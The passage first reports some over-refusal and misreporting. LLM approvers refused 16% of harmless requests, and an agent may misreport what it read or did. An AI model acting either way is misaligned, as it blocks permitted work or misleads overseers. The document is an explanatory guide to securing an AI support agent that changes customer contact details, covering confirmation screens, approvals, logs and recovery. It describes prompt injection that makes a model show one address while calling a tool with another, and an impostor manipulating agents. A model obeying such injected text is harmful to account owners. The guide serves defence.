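People use the word "confirmation" for three procedures that stop different attacks. The simplest is a question from the model, such as "Shall I change your email address to dana.new@example.com?" This lets Dana correct a misunderstanding before anything changes. But the model writes both the question and the tool call, so injected text can get it to show Dana the right address while putting the wrong one in the call.

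Ordinary code can instead draw a screen outside the chat, using the exact call that the policy has put on hold:

```
Change the email address for account 40117
From:  dana.old@example.com
To:    dana.new@example.net
[Approve]   [Cancel]
```

The model wrote none of the text on this screen, and the new address shown is the one that will go into the database. An attacker has changed `example.com` to `example.net`, and Dana has a chance to notice. But the screen doesn't help if a thief is using her account, because he will see it and press "Approve".

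The company can also ask for approval through a channel that was on file before the request, for example by emailing `dana.old@example.com`. A thief who knows only Dana's password can't read or answer that message.

| Problem | Question from the model | Screen drawn by ordinary code | Approval through a channel on file |
|---|---|---|---|
| The model misunderstood Dana | Usually caught | Caught if she reads the screen | Caught if the message shows the new address and she reads it |
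| Injected text changed the address | Easy to hide from her | Caught if she reads the screen | Caught if the message shows the new address and she reads it |
| A thief has her password | Missed | Missed | Stopped |
| A thief has her password and her old mailbox | Missed | Missed | Missed |

The last two methods work well together. The company can send a link to the old address that opens the screen with both values.

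*Approve What, Exactly?* (Kodathala, Pollishetty and Cargill, 2026) compares a well-designed approval to online payment approval under European rules. The code that approves a payment is tied to one amount and one recipient. The payer must see both, and changing either makes the code invalid.

In the same study, misleading descriptions fooled a simulated approver 54% of the time when the agent wrote the approval request, but 3% of the time when ordinary code wrote it from the actual call. Fifteen language models acting as approvers caught 30% of attacks with the agent's wording and 98% with the code's wording, though they also refused 16% of harmless requests that resembled attacks. No people took part, so these figures don't show how often customers would notice a wrong address.

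In the same tests, approving a change on a second device gave no measurable benefit over approving it on a trusted screen on the first device. That result assumes an honest user and a compromised agent. At a support desk, the person looking at the screen may be the thief, so the contact channel already on file still matters.

### Asking the account that may be stolen

An experiment in *Agents of Chaos* shows how a check through another channel can go wrong. A researcher emailed two agents, Doug and Mira, claiming to be their owner, Andy. The researcher wrote that an impostor had taken over Andy's email and Discord accounts and asked the agents to ignore the "fake Andy".

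Both agents were right to reject the email as manipulation, because the story was false. But they checked it by asking for confirmation on Discord. Andy's account replied, "I am still me, your creator," and they accepted this as proof. An impostor in control of the account would have written the same thing. The agents then reassured each other, although both were relying on that one reply.

The researcher offered other evidence, including a photograph. Doug refused it, saying, "If I accept those, I'm letting you define what counts as proof." This is a sensible answer to an attacker, but an owner who really had lost both accounts could not have regained the agents' trust.

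A support desk makes the same mistake if it checks a disputed change of address by writing to the new address. It should use contact details that were on file before the first recent change. If Dana says someone has broken into her old mailbox, the company can't rely on a reply from that mailbox and has to use her phone, the post or an identity check instead.

### What a code sent to the new address proves

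Many companies send a code to a new email address and ask the customer to type it back. This is called proof of possession, meaning evidence that someone controls an address or number. *Digital Identity Guidelines* (2025), guidance from the US standards agency NIST on logging in to government services, defines such a code as a short-lived secret that the company sends to a person's device "to verify its possession".

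Entering the code shows only that a person can read mail sent to the new address, not that they own account 40117. An attacker who asks to put his own address on Dana's account will receive the code and pass, as the hacker in the Instagram video did.

The code is still worth sending because it catches mistakes. If the model drops a letter from Dana's address, the code goes to a stranger or nowhere, and the change never takes effect. The code also prevents a customer from adding someone else's mailbox, so Dana's neighbour doesn't start receiving Dana's bills.

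NIST warns that an attacker may trick a customer into using or handing over a code that links a new device to an account. The message containing the code should therefore explain what the code will do and tell the reader not to share it. Dana should type the code into the company's own page, so that the model never handles it and injected text can't make the agent ask for it.

### A safe sequence for Dana's new address

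The utility can combine these checks as follows:

1. The agent calls `change_email`, and the runtime stores a pending change. Dana's record stays as it was, and the agent tells her that the change is waiting for confirmation.
2. The company's website asks for step-up authentication, which means that a logged-in user proves their identity again before a sensitive action. Dana uses the authenticator app she set up last year. The page shows the old and new addresses.
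3. The company sends a code to the new address, and Dana types it into the same page.
4. The company writes to the old address, describes the change and offers links to approve or cancel it.
5. If Dana approves from the old address, the change can go ahead at once. If nobody answers, it waits seven days while the company sends reminders to the old address and the phone number on file.
6. Ordinary code commits the change, which means that it writes the new address to the record. The company then notifies both addresses.

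The pending change could look like this:

```
{ "change_id":   "chg-7f3a",
  "customer_id": "40117",
  "field":       "email",
  "old_value":   "dana.old@example.com",
  "new_value":   "dana.new@example.com",
  "status":      "pending",
  "expires":     "2026-10-21" }
```

With this design, the agent no longer needs permission to edit the customer table. Its database login can add pending changes, and a separate program with its own login commits them.

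The step-up check has to require something the thief doesn't have. Asking for the password again stops someone who finds Dana's laptop unlocked, but not a thief who knows the password. If Dana has no authenticator app, the company can send a code to the phone number on file, as long as that number hasn't changed recently.

The cancel link should work without a login, because a thief may already have changed Dana's password. The link should open a page with a button instead of acting immediately. Some email security software opens every link in a message to check it, and could otherwise approve or cancel a change without Dana knowing.

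Similarly, NIST requires services to give customers clear instructions for quickly disabling a new device or other means of login that was linked to their account by mistake. The instructions might include a button to press or a contact address. If the notice reads only "your email address has changed", Dana has to find the right department while the thief is using her account.

The company should keep sending security notices to replaced contact details for a month. If an attacker changes Dana's phone number on the first day and email address on the ninth, Dana's original phone will still receive a warning about the second change, even after the first has taken effect. The company should never send login codes to the old number, because somebody else may own it by then.

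### One approval for one change

An agent may carry out an approved action more than once. Suppose the records service changes Dana's address but its reply gets lost. The agent has no confirmation that the change worked, so it tries again.

Xu, Fan and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Single-Use Tokens*, ran 10,152 simulations in which an agent couldn't be sure what had happened to its first call. In 39.8% of them, the agent proposed an equivalent call. The rate was 58.0% when the reply was lost and 46.0% after a timeout.

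Single-use tokens don't fully prevent this. The service that issues tokens may reject a used token and then issue a new one for the same approval, so the approval can be used twice.

Writing the same address twice in a row does no harm, but a late retry can overwrite a newer address. Suppose an attacker gets his address onto Dana's account on Monday, and an employee restores hers on Tuesday. If a stalled process resumes on Wednesday and repeats Monday's call, it will put the attacker's address back.

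Xu and colleagues tie each approval to one customer, one record, one exact operation with all its arguments, and a fixed number of uses. A permanent record of that approval survives crashes, and a new token can't reset the count. If the utility keeps its approvals and customer records in the same database, it can get this protection with one transaction:

```
BEGIN;
UPDATE pending_changes SET status = 'committed'
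  WHERE change_id = 'chg-7f3a' AND status = 'approved'
    AND expires > now();
UPDATE customers SET email = 'dana.new@example.com'
  WHERE customer_id = '40117' AND email = 'dana.old@example.com';
COMMIT;
```

Before the final line, the program checks that each update changed exactly one row. If either didn't, it undoes both. A retry fails at the first update because the status is no longer `approved`. The second update fails if Dana's address has changed since she approved the change, so an old approval can't overwrite a newer value.

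If the records service is a separate system, one transaction can't cover both the approval and the change. Xu and colleagues add a middle stage. The program marks the approval as in use, sends the call with a fixed idempotency key, and marks the approval as spent when a receipt arrives. After a crash, it repeats the call with the same key and gets the earlier result. Their system produced no duplicate effects in 12,000 tests that interrupted it at different points. But the records service has to recognise repeated keys, and duplicate effects occurred again when the test service did not recognise them.

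Sometimes the company can't automatically determine the outcome of a call. ToolFence, by Li and colleagues, holds such calls until the outcome is known, so the agent can't assume the call failed and use the permission again.

Kodathala and colleagues examined how ten agent runtimes handle approvals. In eight, they could test whether an approved call stays the same until it runs, and in four of those eight, the call could change. The company should execute the stored call and never have the model write it again.

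### When the owner has lost the old address

Dana may be changing her email address because her old provider has closed the mailbox. In that case she can't approve anything or receive the company's warnings there.

If she has an authenticator app, she can still pass the step-up check and wait seven days. Getting no reply from the old mailbox is weak evidence that nobody objects, so the waiting period should replace approval only for customers who have passed that check. If she has no app, the utility can use her phone number, post a code to her home or have an employee check her identity documents.

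Preparing for this problem is easier than solving it afterwards. NIST advises services to encourage people to keep two separate means of authentication. A customer can also save a recovery code, a secret the company issues in advance for times when she can't log in normally. She should keep it somewhere other than her email.

Some services accept that a few owners will never regain access to their accounts. IDPro, a professional association for people who build login systems, gives the example of Reddit, where a user who has lost the password, the backup codes and every registered device loses the account "without recourse". IDPro considers this a reasonable choice for some services, depending on the attacks they expect.

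It would be a poor choice for a utility. A Reddit user can open another account, but Dana's account is tied to the meter in her house. The utility can also use physical evidence, such as her postal address and the meter itself. IDPro notes that physical checks aren't free of fraud but are much harder to attack on a large scale.

How strict recovery should be depends on how many owners it locks out for each takeover it prevents. Suppose 1,000 of the utility's 20,000 monthly contact changes come from owners who can't use their old details, and 20 come from thieves. If the company always requires approval through the old channel, it stops all 20 thieves but locks out the 1,000 owners. If it accepts a seven-day wait in place of that approval, and 12 of the 20 victims see a warning in time, eight takeovers succeed and the 1,000 owners get their accounts back after a week.

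The stricter rule therefore prevents eight more takeovers but causes 1,000 more lockouts, or 125 for each takeover prevented. That is hard to justify for an account that shows gas bills. A health service might reasonably choose the stricter rule for part of the record, because a diagnosis can't be made private again once a thief has read it. It could let the patient book appointments again after a week but require an identity check before showing test results.

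### Approval fatigue

Confirmation only works if someone reads the request. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes approval fatigue, in which people who see many requests stop paying close attention to what they approve.

The best measurements of how people respond to confirmation prompts come from programmers who use Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent. According to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026), users approve 97% of its permission prompts. Most of those prompts are probably for safe commands, so the high approval rate doesn't by itself mean that users are careless. Anthropic therefore had a research company hire 1,053 testers and replace one prompt in each session with a clearly dangerous command. Only 13.6% of the testers refused it. The refusal rate fell from about 17% early in a session to about 5% after 50 or more prompts.

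Anthropic published these results to support an automated reviewer, which blocked 89% of the same commands. The testers were also working in a test environment, where a mistake would have had no consequences for them. But *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (2026), a user study, also found that people often approved actions they could have blocked. One group approved 40.3% of the prompts in which an agent was going beyond its task. Another group, whose members had first written their own permission rules, approved 66.8% of such prompts, but the two rates aren't directly comparable because those rules determined which prompts the members saw.

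The design of many approval prompts makes careful reading unlikely. *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* (2026) surveyed 15 commercial systems that ask for approval while an agent works, and found that most ask about every command or call. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) analysed 290 reports of problems with agents and files, and found that user review contributed to 105 of them. The user had turned on automatic approval in 80 of these cases, and in 31 the prompt showed a command but not its effect on the user's files.

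One response is to ask people for confirmation less often. *A Two-Dimensional Framework for AI Agent Design Patterns* (2026) recommends sorting actions by how much damage they could do and whether they can be undone, then blocking the dangerous ones, allowing the low-risk ones automatically and asking a person about only the rest. The utility's policy already follows this pattern. *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), a study of software practitioners, suggests that confirmation prompts should also show whether an action can be undone.

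People seem to read some requests more carefully than others. Anthropic reports that users reject 39% of Claude Code's plans, compared with 3% of its individual permission requests. This difference suggests that people engage more with rare questions about things they care about, although rejecting a plan they disagree with doesn't show that they would spot an attack.

Fatigue should be a small problem for Dana, who may change her email address once in five years, but it is a much bigger problem for employees who approve changes all day. An employee who spends four seconds on each of 300 requests in a shift isn't comparing addresses letter by letter.

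*Agent Reliability Profiles in Financial Services* (2026) recommends testing whether such reviewers catch errors. The company adds deliberately wrong requests to the queue and blocks them before they take effect. It also tracks how long decisions take and how many requests each person rejects or corrects. If reviewers approve most of the planted errors, the company shouldn't count their approval as a safeguard.

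An attacker can keep sending requests until someone tires and approves one. In Kodathala and colleagues' simulations, this worked 45% to 60% of the time even against their own approval system, which limits requests. The utility should allow only one pending change per field and stop accepting new changes after Dana has cancelled two, so that an employee can speak to her before the agent tries again.

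### Logs, limits and alerts

Some bad changes will still get through, so the company needs records that let it find them. For each action, Shah and Kathrotia recommend recording the tool, its arguments, where the values came from, who authorised the call, the approval's identifier and how many times the agent has used it. An entry for Dana's request might be:

```
{ "time":        "2026-10-07T10:02:11Z",
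  "actor":       "support-agent",
  "acting_for":  "customer-40117",
  "tool":        "change_email",
  "new_email":   "dana.new@example.com",
  "source":      "typed by the customer in this session",
  "approval_id": "chg-7f3a",
  "times_used":  1 }
```

The software around the model should write this entry, because the model may misreport what it read or did. The log has to be stored where the agent can't edit it. Each entry can include a digital fingerprint of the previous one, so that changing or deleting an entry leaves a visible mismatch.

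Shah and Kathrotia tested their design on 240 simulated runs, half of which contained a planted fault. A log of tool calls alone revealed 16.7% of the faults, and their full records revealed 98.3%. Shah and Kathrotia designed both the faults and the records, so a company should expect a smaller benefit in practice. But the simple log's poor result is believable, because it doesn't show where an address came from.

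Logs of contact changes also contain personal data. Shah and Kathrotia suggest keeping the full text in a restricted store and using coded fingerprints of identifiers in the main log. An employee investigating one account then doesn't need to see other people's old phone numbers.

Rate limits give the utility time to react. It might allow five recovery attempts an hour for each account and 50 for each internet address, counting by the customer's address, not its own server's. The limit has to cover requests for new codes as well as wrong guesses. Someone with five guesses at a six-digit code has a 1 in 200,000 chance of success, but with 100,000 new codes and five guesses at each, the chance rises to about 39%.

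A limit on the agent's total changes per hour is useful too. Twenty thousand contact changes a month is about 28 an hour on average, so the company can pause the tool automatically if the agent makes 200 in an hour. An attack like Zenity's would hit that limit quickly.

Alerts should look for combinations that an attacker needs and most customers don't:

- a contact change followed by a password reset within a day;
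- the same new address or phone number on several unrelated accounts;
- a reset message to an address that was never on file;
- a contact change followed by a request for a refund or a new bank account.

Honest customers will trigger the first alert when they tidy up an old account. If 2% of the 20,000 monthly changes lead to a reset, employees will have 400 cases to check, or about 13 a day. The third alert should almost never go off by accident. The Instagram takeovers went on for more than six weeks before Meta discovered them. A separate program that compared reset messages with the addresses on file could have flagged the first takeover.

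### Undoing a change

The utility needs to know Dana's old address to restore it. It should keep a history of each contact field, with the old value, the new value, the time and the identifier of the approved change. If the database stores only the current address, an employee has to ask the caller, who may be the thief, for the old one.

When Dana reports a takeover and proves her identity through a channel the thief hasn't touched, the order of repair matters:

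1. Freeze contact changes and payments on the account.
2. End every login session and revoke the tokens issued to agents and other software.
3. Cancel all unused reset links, codes and pending changes.
4. Restore the email address and phone number from before the first suspicious change.
5. Have Dana set a new password, and remove any device, authenticator app or carer's permission that the thief added.
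6. Review everything else that happened on the account since the first suspicious change.

If an employee restores the address while a thief is still logged in, the thief can change it again. Restoring the previous address can also fail, because if the thief changed the address twice, the previous one is also the thief's.

An attacker can use the undo process to take over an account. Suppose Dana changes her address herself, and months later someone breaks into her old mailbox and finds the company's notice. If its link still restores the old address, the intruder can use it to take her account. Before the change takes effect, the link can safely cancel it, because that leaves everything as it was. Afterwards, the link should only freeze the account and alert an employee, and it should expire when the company stops sending notices to the old address.

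Restoring the record doesn't undo what happened while the thief had access. Shah and Kathrotia point out that nobody can roll back a sent message or a submitted form. If the thief wrote to the support desk as Dana and got a refund, the utility has to recover the money separately. It may also need to contact anyone who received a message in her name.

The company also can't take back information that the thief has read. It can replace a customer number or a stored payment token, but it can't give Dana a new date of birth. Her bills may show where she lives, and the energy use on them may show when the house is usually empty. The thief can use these details months later to answer security questions at another company.

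The utility should therefore log what each session viewed as well as what it changed. It can then tell Dana which bills the thief opened and which letters went to his address, so she knows which other companies to warn. It can also limit the damage by hiding old bills and bank details for a week after any contact change, unless the customer passes another identity check.
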